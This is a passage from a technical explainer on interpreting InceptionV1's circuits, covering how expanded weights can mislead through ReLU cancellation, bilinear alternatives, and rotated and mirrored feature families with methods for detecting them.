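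Without the positive constant in the approximation, a neuron with only negative inputs could never be on, and would respond to neither colour nor its absence. The constant comes from the biases, so a drawing of expanded weights omits it. The expanded weights show what stops mixed3b 208 from firing, but describing it as a detector for absent colour also requires its visualization or activations, to establish that it fires for black-and-white centres.

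The approximation would matter more if the neuron received further excitation, such as an input that adds 3 to the final pre-activation. With both colour neurons at 1, the true output would then be 2, but the approximation would give 0. Once $B$ has reached zero, more colour can't reduce it further, but the expanded weights keep subtracting. The expanded weights are therefore better evidence that colour inhibits mixed3b 208 than of how strongly several colours inhibit it together.

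The path between conv2d2 and neuron 208 also includes more nonlinear steps than a single bottleneck jump. The signal passes through max pooling and normalization, then the ReLUs of mixed3a, and then a bottleneck in mixed3b, because the neuron is in the 3x3 branch. Some routes also cross another bottleneck inside mixed3a. The final pattern is encouragingly simple, but it comes from a version of the network in which all these steps are linear.

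### Smooth patterns across several layers

The grids get larger as the path gets longer. Mixed3b 268, another neuron in the 3x3 branch, has a 3x3 window on mixed3a. Some neurons in mixed3a have a 5x5 window, so the two windows together cover 7x7 positions in the pooled output of conv2d2. The pooling uses a 3x3 window that moves two positions at a time, so these correspond to 15x15 positions in conv2d2 itself. One more 3x3 convolution extends this to 17x17 positions in conv2d1, or 289 expanded weights for each pair of neurons.

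When Voss and colleagues drew these weights for mixed3b 268, they found smooth regions of positive and negative values, which they compared to pictures of electron orbitals. The exact shapes vary from neuron to neuron, but Voss and colleagues write that they did not cherry-pick the example and that this smoothness is typical of weights expanded through several layers. They were not sure how to interpret it, but thought it suggested rich spatial structure on the scale of several layers.

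Some of the smoothness may come from multiplying simple kernels together. Applying one more [1, 2, 1] blur to the earlier edge detector, [1, 2, 0, −2, −1], gives

$$[1,\;4,\;5,\;0,\;-5,\;-4,\;-1]$$

The result has a smooth positive region on one side and a smooth negative region on the other, much like one kind of orbital, but it comes from two blurs and a subtraction. If InceptionV1's kernels are mostly uniform patterns and simple gradients, like those in VGG16 and ResNet50, their products would often look smooth even when the later neuron detects nothing with that shape.

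Multiplying weights does not by itself guarantee smooth patterns. If every kernel had independent random weights with mean zero, the expanded weights would tend to be larger near the centre, where more routes meet, but neighbouring weights would not tend to have the same sign. Smooth patterns therefore reflect something about the trained weights, unless the linear substitutes produced them.

Replacing max pooling with an average or a sum could have made the expanded weights smooth. Both give equal weight to all nine positions in the pooling window, and neighbouring windows overlap, so nearby positions in conv2d2 receive similar expanded weights regardless of what the network has learned. The path from conv2d1 to mixed3b 268 passes through this pooling. Shuffling the nine or 25 values within each trained kernel and expanding the weights again would help separate the effect of pooling from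 that of learning, because any remaining smoothness could not depend on how training had arranged those values.

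## When multiplied weights give the wrong answer

Neuron 345 in mixed3b responds where fine texture meets a smoother region, whichever side the texture is on. It combines high-low frequency detectors from mixed3a that face opposite ways. Neuron 89 in conv2d2 strongly influences those detectors, and through them it influences mixed3b 345. But when Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights through, the connection from conv2d2 89 to mixed3b 345 almost disappeared.

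Multiplying the weights gives the wrong answer for mixed3b 345 because two sets of routes cancel. A detector for fine texture on the left usually has positive weights from high-frequency neurons on the left of its window and negative weights from those on the right. The detector facing the other way has the opposite signs. Both detectors excite mixed3b 345. For a position on the left, the routes through one detector therefore give a positive product, and the routes through the other give a negative product of similar size. Their sum, the expanded weight, is close to zero. In the real network, the ReLUs switch off whichever detector faces the wrong way, so high frequencies excite mixed3b 345 in some contexts and inhibit it in others.

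A reader who ranked the 192 neurons of conv2d2 by expanded weight would leave out conv2d2 89, and nothing in the resulting diagram would show the error.

### An absolute difference

Let $a$ be the amount of fine texture on the left and $b$ the amount on the right. A minimal boundary detector is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) = \lvert a-b\rvert$$

Each ReLU stands for one high-low detector. The output is 0 when the texture is the same on both sides and positive when there is a boundary in either direction.

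Ignoring the ReLUs gives $(a-b)+(b-a)=0$, so the expanded weights are (0, 0) and neither input appears to matter. But the gradient of the true output is (1, −1) when $a$ is larger and (−1, 1) when $b$ is larger. For example, when $a=3$ and $b=1$, the output is 2, and a small increase in $a$ raises it by the same amount. If the two values are swapped, the output is still 2, but a small increase in $a$ lowers it.

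Partial cancellation can be more misleading than complete cancellation. If the weight on the first ReLU is 1.2 instead of 1, the neuron responds strongly to both directions, and $b$ excites it whenever $b$ is the larger input. But the expanded weights are (0.2, −0.2), which look like those of a weak detector for texture on the left that $b$ inhibits.

One can also write out exactly what the multiplication discards. For any pre-activation $h$,

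$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = \tfrac12 h + \tfrac12\lvert h\rvert$$

Expanded weights replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(h) = \frac{1}{2}(h + |h|)$ with $h$, which doubles the linear part and drops the absolute value. If later weights combine several ReLUs so that their linear parts cancel, only the absolute values remain, which expanded weights omit.

### Gates as a matrix

In general, let $W_1$ be the weights from the earlier layer to the intermediate neurons and $W_2$ the weights from those neurons to the later one. For a particular input $x$, the pre-activation of the later neuron is

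$$z = W_2\,D(x)\,(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

where the diagonal matrix $D(x)$ holds the gates, one for every intermediate neuron at every position in the window. The true local weights for this input are $W_2D(x)W_1$, and expanded weights replace $D$ with the identity matrix.

In the absolute-difference example, $D$ has the diagonal (1, 0) when $a$ is larger and (0, 1) when $b$ is larger. The expanded weights correspond to both gates being on, which no input can produce because $a$ and $b$ would each have to be larger than the other.

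An obvious improvement is to average the local weights over many images. Because $W_1$ and $W_2$ stay the same, the average is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[W_2D(x)W_1\bigr]=W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(p)\,W_1$$

where $p$ lists the firing rates, the share of cases in which each intermediate neuron is on. Expanded weights use a rate of 1 for all of them, and exaggerating the routes through rarely active neurons in this way can even reverse a sign. Suppose an input reaches a later neuron through one intermediate neuron that is on 90% of the time, with a product of 1, and through another that is on 5% of the time, with a product of −3. The expanded weight is −2, which suggests inhibition. The average weight is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, so a small increase in the input usually excites the later neuron.

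Averaging does not solve the problem of mixed3b 345, however. If $a$ is larger in half of the images, both firing rates are 0.5 and the average weights are again (0, 0). If $a$ is larger in 70% of them, the average is (0.4, −0.4), which has the wrong signs for the other 30%. In photographs, $a$ is probably larger about half the time, since an object's textured side can face either way.

The table compares three circuits that use the same intermediate pre-activations, assuming that $a$ and $b$ are each larger half of the time.

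| Circuit | What it computes | Expanded weights | Average weights | True local weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | $a-b$ | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $a-b$ if positive, otherwise 0 | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) or (0, 0) |

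The second circuit is exactly linear despite its two ReLUs, and averaging gives the right weights. So the error from ignoring a ReLU depends on the weights that follow it as well as on how often it is active.

Over several layers, firing rates are not enough either. If two neurons on a route are each on in 10% of images, the route is open in 10% of images if they always fire together, 1% if they fire independently, and none if they never fire together. Multiplying their rates gives 1% in every case. The path from conv2d2 89 to mixed3b 345 crosses the ReLUs of mixed3a and of two bottlenecks, so it is safer to calculate the gradient on each image and average than to multiply rates.

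### Regions where the weights are exact

A single set of weights describes the circuit for all inputs that produce the same gates, but not for every image. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a gate pattern form a convex polytope, a region bounded by flat surfaces. In the absolute-difference example, the line $a=b$ separates two such regions. A network with $N$ ReLUs has at most $2^N$ gate patterns, though many may be impossible, like the pattern with both gates on in this example.

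Max pooling fits this account because it is also linear as long as the same positions hold the maxima. Local response normalization doesn't fit, so an analysis by region would have to start from the normalized activations of conv2d2 or accept weights that change slightly within a region.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, propose treating groups of neighbouring regions as the units of explanation. They give each region a code with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The number of places where two inputs' codes differ (their Hamming distance) is the number of neurons that switch on or off between those inputs. When a single neuron switches, the local weights change by exactly the products of weights that pass through it. Neighbouring regions should therefore behave alike unless the neuron that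 switches between them has unusually large weights.

They tested the idea on a PyTorch version of InceptionV1, which includes batch normalization that the original lacks. They calculated the density of gate changes between two activation vectors by dividing the number of changes by the distance between the vectors. This density was slightly but significantly higher for pairs of images from different categories than for pairs from the same category. The difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. In the language model GPT-2 small, clustering the codes alone grouped passages with related meanings, so the gates seem to separate cases that matter to the network.

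But counting gates does not measure how much the computation changes. When Black and colleagues multiplied a layer's activations by increasingly large factors, the predicted category often changed where few gates did. They also found combinations of neurons that kept a largely consistent meaning across many regions, in both InceptionV1 and GPT-2. This is some evidence that a single linear description can hold widely, as the Distill articles assume. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their approach replaces features that are valid everywhere with ones valid only locally, and they are unsure whether this is worthwhile.

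### Three remedies and their costs

Voss and colleagues name three techniques that could reveal cases like mixed3b 345: finding the largest achievable gradient between two neurons, looking at the gradient on one example, and factoring the gradients from many examples. They leave the details to a future article, but the absolute-difference circuit can illustrate each technique.

The largest achievable gradient is the strongest excitation that one neuron can exert on another under any gates that an input can produce. For input $a$ in the example, it is 1. Applying the same idea to inhibition gives −1, and this pair of numbers is far more informative than an expanded weight of 0. One can bound both from the stored weights. Let $E$ be the expanded weight and $A$ the result of repeating the multiplication with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The positive routes then add up to

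$$E^{+}=\tfrac12(A+E)$$

and the negative ones to

$$E^{-}=\tfrac12(E-A)$$

Here $A=2$ and $E=0$, so the limits are 1 and −1. The true gradient always lies within these limits, but it may not reach them, because two positive routes may pass through neurons that are never active together.

Finding the exact maximum is much harder. The 800 bottleneck ReLUs in the window of mixed3b 345 have more than $10^{240}$ combinations of on and off. Optimizing an image, as in feature visualization, doesn't work directly, because the gradient is constant within a region and gives the optimizer no direction to follow. We would have to replace the ReLUs with smooth functions or search a large collection of images, and neither is guaranteed to find the maximum. Even if we found it, we still wouldn't know how often the best case occurs.

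The bounds can also flag too many connections. If 576 routes have products of equal size and random signs, their sum is typically about 24 times the size of one product, while $A$ is 576 times that size. So substantial cancellation is normal on a long path, and a small ratio of $E$ to $A$ is a reason to investigate a connection but doesn't prove that its expanded weight is wrong.

Ordinary backpropagation through the real ReLUs and pooling gives the gradient on one example. With texture on the left, the gradient is (1, −1), which correctly shows that $a$ excites the detector and $b$ inhibits it. But it describes only one region. At $a=1$ and $b=0$, it predicts that raising $b$ to 2 would lower the output from 1 to −1, but the true output would be 1 again because the other detector switches on. The gradient also depends on which image the reader chooses, so it loses the main advantage of studying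 weights.

Factoring the gradients from many images is a way to find the main cases automatically. Suppose 100 images contain 50 boundaries of each kind. Their gradients form a table with 50 rows of (1, −1) and 50 of (−1, 1). The average row is (0, 0), but a factorization that allows only non-negative amounts of each factor per image recovers two factors, one for each direction. If negative amounts are also allowed, a single factor, (1, −1), is enough, with opposite signs for the two kinds of image. That factor still shows that the connection is strong, but it doesn't separate the two cases.

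This also explains why factoring the weights of a boundary detector groups both directions together. Its weights from high-low detectors facing either way are positive, so they don't distinguish the two directions. The high-low detectors differ in when they fire, and a gradient reflects this because it is computed for a particular image. Factoring gradients requires choosing the images and the number of factors, then working out what each factor represents. A case that occurs in one image in a thousand contributes very little to the table, so the factorization can easily miss it.

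The root mean square of a set of gradients is a simpler statistic that can serve as a first check. Each gradient is squared before averaging, so opposite signs do not cancel. In the example, the root mean square is 1 for each input, although the mean is 0. A large root mean square with a mean near zero indicates a connection whose sign depends on the context.

### Checking a product against real responses

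How much any of this matters for a particular diagram is an empirical question. One can test a set of expanded weights as follows:

1. Collect images that played no part in choosing the neurons or the linear substitutes.
2. At many positions, record the earlier layer's activations and the later neuron's true pre-activation.
3. Predict the pre-activation from the expanded weights and their constant $c_o$.
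4. Compare the squared error with the error from always predicting the average.
5. Find the intermediate neurons responsible for the largest errors, and repeat the comparison separately for images where their gates are on and off.

Correlation alone is not enough for the fourth step. The second circuit in the table has expanded weights twice as large as they should be, and their predictions would correlate perfectly with its output.

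For one intermediate layer, the fifth step has an exact formula. If the intermediate neurons have pre-activations $h_m$ and weights $w_m$ to the later neuron, then

$$\text{true value}-\text{linear prediction}=\sum_m w_m\max(0,-h_m)$$

Each neuron that is off adds to the error in proportion to how far its pre-activation is below zero. For example, mixed3b 379 has an average pre-activation of about −200. If it connects to a later neuron with a weight of 0.1, the linear prediction subtracts 20 from that neuron's input when the pre-activation is −200, while the real contribution is 0. On a longer path, one can find where most of the error arises by making the ReLUs linear one layer at a time.

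It also helps to fit the best linear prediction to a separate set of images. For the path from conv2d2 to mixed3b 345, the fit estimates up to 9 × 9 × 192 = 15,552 weights from the pooled activations, which is feasible because every image supplies 784 positions. If the fitted weights predict well and the expanded weights do not, the path is roughly linear but the multiplication used the wrong slopes. If neither predicts well, no single set of weights can describe the path. In the absolute-difference example, with both cases equally common and otherwise alike, the best linear prediction gives $a$ and $b$ the same weight, so it can use the total amount of texture but not the difference between the two sides. If the total never varies, the prediction does no better than a constant.

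A limited search found no published measurement of this error for InceptionV1. Voss and colleagues show the weights that cancel at mixed3b 345, but they do not measure the size of the error or estimate how many other neurons have it.

The closest related measurement concerns the activation functions themselves. Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, define an "affinity score" for each activation function in a trained vision network:

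$$\rho = 1-\frac{d\bigl(T(X),Y\bigr)}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Y}}$$

Here $X$ is the activation function's input and $Y$ its output over a set of images. $T$ is a linear map plus a constant that carries $X$ as close as possible to $Y$ under a normal approximation, $d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, and $\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_Y$ is the total variance of the output. A score of 1 means the function acts linearly on the data. A ReLU's score depends on its inputs, and is 1 if they are all positive. Bouniot and colleagues found that leading vision networks tended to use their activation functions more linearly over time, until vision transformers reversed the trend in 2020.

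A high score for every ReLU on a path would be reassuring, but a moderate score is hard to interpret. The first two circuits in the table have the same ReLUs with the same inputs, so they get the same scores, even though one circuit is perfectly linear and the other computes an absolute value. The circuits differ in their later weights, which the score does not include.

### Layers that multiply exactly

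Another way to avoid the error is to train networks without ReLUs, using nonlinear layers that algebra can handle exactly. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them:

$$y=(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=x^{\mathsf T}Qx$$

The matrix $Q$ has one weight for each pair of inputs. A bilinear boundary detector could use $w=v=(1,-1)$, which gives

$$y=(a-b)^2,\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

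These weights do not cancel. The matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, −1). The eigenvector's contribution is squared, so its sign does not matter and a single pattern covers both directions of the boundary.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained network with this structure. The network had to answer "true" if a picture of a digit resembled a particular "1" or its negative, with light and dark exchanged. One large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was enough to do the task. The eigenvector's positive regions matched the "1", and its negative regions matched the negative image. The task came from a public challenge to work out what an ordinary network had learned. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge using several methods and knowledge of the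 data. Pearce and colleagues used only weights, but they had to replace the original network with a bilinear one.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) extends the idea to convolutions. It multiplies the outputs of two convolutions and decomposes the result into "eigenfilters", patterns that cover both the window and the input channels. Networks built this way learned to play four simple video games about as well as a ReLU version or better. The matrix for one product of two filters has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, which makes it less surprising that keeping two eigenfilters for each output channel preserved full performance in the maze game.

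Pairwise weights also make it harder to choose which connections to examine. A bilinear neuron with 256 input channels and the same 5x5 window as mixed3b 342 would have a $Q$ with 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 41 million entries. The network would store only two lists of 6,400 weights, but a reader who wanted to know how particular inputs interact would have to choose among the pairs.

Each further bilinear layer doubles the highest power of the input, so three layers can produce terms that multiply eight inputs together. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) analyse the layers in an exact factored form, which avoids writing out the full expression. On photographs of house numbers, their three-layer network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network. They could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions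 without losing accuracy. In the first two bilinear layers, about 90% of the size of the pairwise weights came from pairs that included a constant input, which makes those layers nearly linear. Analysing each layer by itself missed this structure.

An exact form also covers untested inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare two networks of this type by taking a normalized inner product of their complete sets of weights. The result is 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. They trained a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner, which it did 96% of the time. To test how clearly each similarity measure detected this change, they took its average within the groups of models from before and after the diamond training, then subtracted its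 average between the groups. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on ordinary images, 0.24 for all the weights, and 0.43 for only the weights for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing about the diamond beforehand. A factorization of gradients from ordinary photographs could also miss a rare case of this kind if the photographs don't include it.

Studying bilinear networks does not correct errors in a reading of InceptionV1. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that layers with other nonlinear activations have no equivalent form, and that a bilinear layer has to be trained from scratch. Its image experiments used digits, clothing, house numbers and simple games, all much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. A bilinear classifier trained on ImageNet might well contain boundary detectors too, but it would have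 learned its own weights for them, and we could not use those weights to determine what conv2d2 89 contributes to mixed3b 345.

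## Weight patterns that repeat across rotated and mirrored features

The high-low frequency detectors whose routes cancel at mixed3b 345 have roughly the same weights in different orientations. Rotating the weight grids of a detector for fine texture on the left by 180 degrees gives roughly the weights of a detector for fine texture on the right. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes many such repetitions in InceptionV1, among weights that training could have set independently. A reader who recognizes one can interpret a single detector and then check that the others follow the same pattern. A ReLU also preserves the repetition, though it may not preserve the sign of a multiplied weight.

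### Equivariance as a condition on the weights

A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a corresponding way:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in some set, such as all shifts or all quarter turns. If the output does not change at all, the function is invariant. Convolution is equivariant to shifts: moving a photograph to the right moves the grid of activations to the right, apart from complications at the edges and in layers that skip positions.

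InceptionV1 has curve detectors in ten orientations. Rotating a curve about one position lowers the activation of one detector and raises that of the next, so a rotation $g$ of the image reorders the neurons. A family is a set of neurons in one layer that detect transformed versions of the same feature.

The matching condition on the weights is

$$W(a\to b)=W\bigl(T(a)\to T(b)\bigr)$$

where $T$ replaces each neuron with its transformed version. In a convolution, every weight also has a position in a grid, and a rotation has to move it. Written with the four indices,

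$$W(u,v,i,o)=W\bigl(R(u,v),\,T(i),\,T(o)\bigr)$$

where $R$ rotates the offset $(u,v)$. A quarter turn maps a 5x5 grid exactly onto itself. A turn of 36 degrees does not, because most of the rotated positions fall between grid points, so ten evenly spaced curve detectors can satisfy the condition only approximately. The members of a family also need the same bias, which a drawing of the weights does not show.

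Convolution guarantees equivariance to shifts, since the weight between two neurons depends only on their relative position. Nothing in InceptionV1 guarantees it for rotation, reflection or colour, but Olah and colleagues found at least some equivariance in every model they studied that was trained on natural images.

### Rotation, reflection, hue and scale

Rotated copies are common in the early layers, among detectors for curves, lines, edges and high-low frequency boundaries. A curve must turn 360 degrees before the same neuron responds again, a line 180 degrees and a hatched texture 90. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right mirrored pairs become more prominent. The mirrored pairs include detectors for dog snouts, S-shaped curves and a human beside an animal.

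Colour detectors vary in hue. A colour centre-surround detector responds to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it, and versions in different hues occur as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Circle detectors vary in size, but the small ones are in early layers and the large ones in later layers, so they do not form a family within one layer.

Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. They vary in both hue and orientation. Rotating either one by 180 degrees turns a detector for green on the left and purple on the right into one for purple on the left and green on the right. Eight hues and eight orientations would therefore give 64 combinations but only 32 different detectors.

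Olah and colleagues also include looser cases, such as detectors for the same kind of dog head with a short or a long snout. No simple operation on a photograph lengthens a snout, and unlike rotation, lengthening does not lead back to the start when repeated. Such pairs may still have matching weights, but researchers cannot test them by transforming a photograph and checking whether the activation moves from one neuron to the other.

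### How rotated features are built and combined

The circuit for high-low frequency detectors is invariant to equivariant. Its inputs are the high-frequency and low-frequency weight factors, which respond to texture mostly regardless of its angle. Rotating the image doesn't change these inputs, so $T(a)=a$, and the condition requires only that the weight grids from one factor to two detectors are rotations of each other. For example, the high-frequency factor might have positive weights on the left for one detector and at the top for another, with the low-frequency factor's positive weights on the opposite side each time.

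An equivariant-to-invariant circuit combines features that differ only in orientation into one that responds the same way at every orientation. For example, several green-purple contrast detectors feed a centre-surround neuron that responds to green with purple around it. At the right edge of the green centre, the useful input is the detector with green on its left and purple on its right. At the top edge, it is the one with green below and purple above. Rotating the image by a quarter turn changes which detector responds at each position, but the total input stays the same. Olah and colleagues describe the weights as the high-low pattern transposed, with inputs and outputs swapped.

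InceptionV1 sometimes uses these arrangements one after the other. It combines a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor into detectors for colour on one side and none on the other, in many orientations. It then combines those into detectors for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse. Similar circuits appear at different scales. Small curve detectors in conv2d2 feed into a small circle detector in mixed3a, and large curve detectors in mixed3b feed into a large one in mixed4a.

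In an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit, the input and output neurons both have orientations, and the weight between them depends on the difference in orientation. Early curve detectors excite later ones of the same orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. From one later detector to the next, the inputs shift by one orientation and the weight grids rotate too. The weights between two layers of colour centre-surround detectors similarly depend on the difference in hue. Detectors excite later ones of the same hue, inhibit those of a slightly different hue, and have weights near zero to those of a very different hue.

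A circuit can treat two transformations differently. InceptionV1's line detectors are more active when the colours on the two sides of the line differ, and less active when the colour changes along the line. Rotating the image changes which line detector responds, but changing the contrasting hues does not. Olah and colleagues classify this circuit as equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation and equivariant-to-invariant for hue.

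### Four curve detectors and a ReLU

Suppose a layer has four curve detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the next layer has four more. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore positions and biases, and let the weight depend only on relative orientation: +2 for the same orientation, −2 for the opposite one, and 0 for a quarter turn either way. With later detectors as rows and earlier ones as columns, the weights are

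$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2&0\\0&2&0&-2\\-2&0&2&0\\0&-2&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. Four numbers therefore determine all 16 weights. The table shows what happens when an image that activates the earlier detectors at 3, 1, 1 and 0 rotates in quarter turns.

| Rotation of the image | Earlier activations | Pre-activations | Outputs |
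|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 4, 2, −4, −2 | 4, 2, 0, 0 |
| 90° | 0, 3, 1, 1 | −2, 4, 2, −4 | 0, 4, 2, 0 |
| 180° | 1, 0, 3, 1 | −4, −2, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 4, 2 |

Every quarter turn moves each list one place to the right. The weights account for this up to the pre-activations, and the ReLU preserves it because it applies the same function to each neuron separately. If $P$ is any reordering of the neurons, then

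$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Pz)=P\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

The next layer receives a reordered list, so the same argument applies if its weights also satisfy the condition. This works for any number of layers, whichever gates are on, because the gates move with the neurons. In the table, the first two gates are on in the top row, and the second and third are on in the row below.

A claim about symmetry is more robust than a claim about a sign. In the absolute-difference circuit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, swapping $a$ and $b$ swaps the two ReLU terms and leaves the output unchanged. The expanded weights, (0, 0), have the same symmetry, but they wrongly imply that the output doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$. Expanded weights can therefore rotate consistently from one neuron to the next and still misdescribe how those neurons respond.

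An invertible linear map gives the same result before or after a ReLU only if it just reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. Replacing two neurons with their sum and difference, for example, does not meet this condition. If their values are 1 and 2, taking the sum and difference first gives 3 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 3 and 0. Applying the ReLU first leaves 1 and 2 unchanged, so the result is 3 and −1. This restriction is a good reason to look for rotated copies among individual neurons.

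Other parts of InceptionV1 also make exact symmetry between rotated or mirrored features harder. Local response normalization depends on which channels are neighbours, so reordering the channels changes its result. Max pooling treats every channel alike, but where its window moves two positions at a time, a rotated image may not line up with the same windows. Neurons in different branches can also have different window sizes, and a neuron with a 3x3 window can exactly match one with a 5x5 window only if the outer 16 weights in each 5x5 grid are zero.

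### Finding a family and checking it

Olah and colleagues found families largely by looking through neurons, which they say can take quite a bit of work. One can then check a candidate family as follows:

1. Use feature visualizations to put the neurons in order, for example by the angle of the curve they seem to detect.
2. Take images that strongly activate one neuron, rotate them in small steps, and record every neuron's response. Each neuron should respond most at its own angle, and the response curves should have similar shapes.
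3. Put the neurons on a common scale, using the typical size of their activations.
4. Rotate the weight grids of one neuron, exchange each input for its rotated version, and subtract the result from the grids of the next neuron. Compare the biases too.
5. Look at the largest differences that remain, then repeat the comparison for the weights to the following layer.

The group's study of curve detectors includes the rotation test in the second step. That test can miss an exception if none of the chosen images reveals it, whereas comparing the weights covers every connection. The third step is necessary because neurons that behave alike can still have weights of different sizes if their activations are on different scales.

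Families also have gaps, where no neuron detects the feature at a certain angle, and a gap can affect responses at other angles too. In the example above, rotating the image by 270 degrees gives earlier activations of 1, 1, 0 and 3, and the outputs should be 2, 0, 0 and 4. Without the 270-degree detector in either layer, the remaining outputs are 2, 2 and 0. The strongest response is missing, and the 90-degree detector fires when it shouldn't because nothing inhibits it. A real network may compensate with other weights, or the missing feature may be spread over several neurons, as later work with sparse autoencoders suggests for some curves.

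Olah and colleagues also warn about smaller departures, which a reader would miss by treating each neuron as a plain copy. One neuron may have slightly different connections from the rest of its family or respond to something extra. They chose the four curve detectors, which have clean weights and even spacing, to make the circuit "as simple and pedagogical as possible", and the hue detectors because their circuit is straightforward, so the examples are not a random sample. Some other colour neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights.

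The examples therefore show that some circuits in InceptionV1 closely follow the weight condition, but not how many. Adding up the differences left over in the fourth step across all the families in a layer would give an estimate. Olah and colleagues say that the vast majority of features in early vision seem to be equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these, but this is their overall impression, not a measurement.

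### A network with 16 forced rotations

If curve detectors are one feature in many orientations, a network that has to use the same weights for every orientation should still learn them. Olah and colleagues tested this with a network loosely based on InceptionV1, which they trained on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They did not tune the network and describe its test accuracy as "abysmal".

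In the layer corresponding to InceptionV1's mixed3b, Olah and colleagues found counterparts to several of InceptionV1's large feature families. These included detectors for curves, boundaries, fur that parts in a particular direction, and "divots", which are sharp curves that stick out. They regard this as a successful and far from trivial prediction, and as some protection against qualitative researchers fooling themselves.

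A rotation-equivariant network could have learned quite different templates, so the presence of familiar ones suggests that the research group had correctly identified what varies within each family and what stays the same. It also makes it less likely that curve detectors are an accident of one training run. The 16 copies of each template are not themselves evidence, because the architecture guarantees them.

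But the test is loose, because Olah and colleagues matched the features by eye and did not list predictions before training or count the features that had no counterpart. Curve detectors evidently form even in a network that classifies photographs badly, so their presence does not show that they are needed to classify well. The match is also between features, so it gives little evidence about whether the weights between them are the same as in InceptionV1.

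### Detecting families automatically

In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) later replaced much of the manual search with a trained model that builds on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations for an image using a few active features from a large dictionary. A group crosscoder instead takes the activations for the original image and predicts the activations for all its rotated and mirrored versions.

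Gorton trained the crosscoder on mixed3b with 32 versions of each image, made from 16 rotations with and without a reflection. She recorded the activations at one point in each image and tracked that point as the image turned. The layer has 480 neurons, so each feature in the dictionary is a list of 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers, with one block of 480 for each version of the image.

Rotating a feature then only requires moving its blocks around. To compare two features, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements of one and keeps the highest cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

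$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\bigl(f_i,\;g(f_j)\bigr)$$

Two curve features at different angles get a high similarity score because some rearrangement turns one into the other. Gorton mapped the features so that similar ones were close together, and they formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had previously proposed by hand. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct clusters.

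This comparison favours the crosscoder somewhat, because Gorton used the rotation-matching score for its features and plain cosine similarity for the others. The first score would tend to bring rotated copies together even if the two dictionaries were equally good. Comparing the blocks within a single feature avoids this problem. The blocks of a curve feature matched again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature matched after 180 degrees, as geometry requires. The crosscoder had no information about which features were curves and which were lines. These results support the families as descriptions of what mixed3b responds to, though Gorton did not examine the weights that produce the responses.

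A layer's activations can also change predictably when an image rotates, even if the layer has no families of neurons whose weights are rotated copies of each other. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) trained a single matrix to predict how a layer's activations change when an image of simple shapes turns by 90 degrees. The matrix explained more than 97% of the variance in each of three networks: a small convolutional network, a small fully connected one, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. This is a weaker property than reordering because the matrix may mix neurons in any proportion.

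### When a symmetric network must have symmetric layers

Families would be less surprising if they followed from a symmetry of the whole network. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi et al., 2026) proves a theorem of this kind. In the simplest case, mirror symmetry, a network gives the same answer for every image and its mirror image. Mirroring an image has the same effect on the first layer as mirroring that layer's weights, so mirroring those weights does not change the function this network computes.

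The next step requires the weights to be identifiable, meaning that the network's function determines them up to trivial changes. In a ReLU network, these are reordering the neurons in a layer and rescaling them by positive factors. If the original and mirrored networks compute the same function, their weights can differ only by such changes. Mirroring the first layer must therefore give back the same neurons, up to order and scale, so each neuron is either its own mirror image or has a mirrored partner. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn, once its inputs are reordered to match the layer before it.

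Without identifiability, the conclusion can fail. A ReLU satisfies
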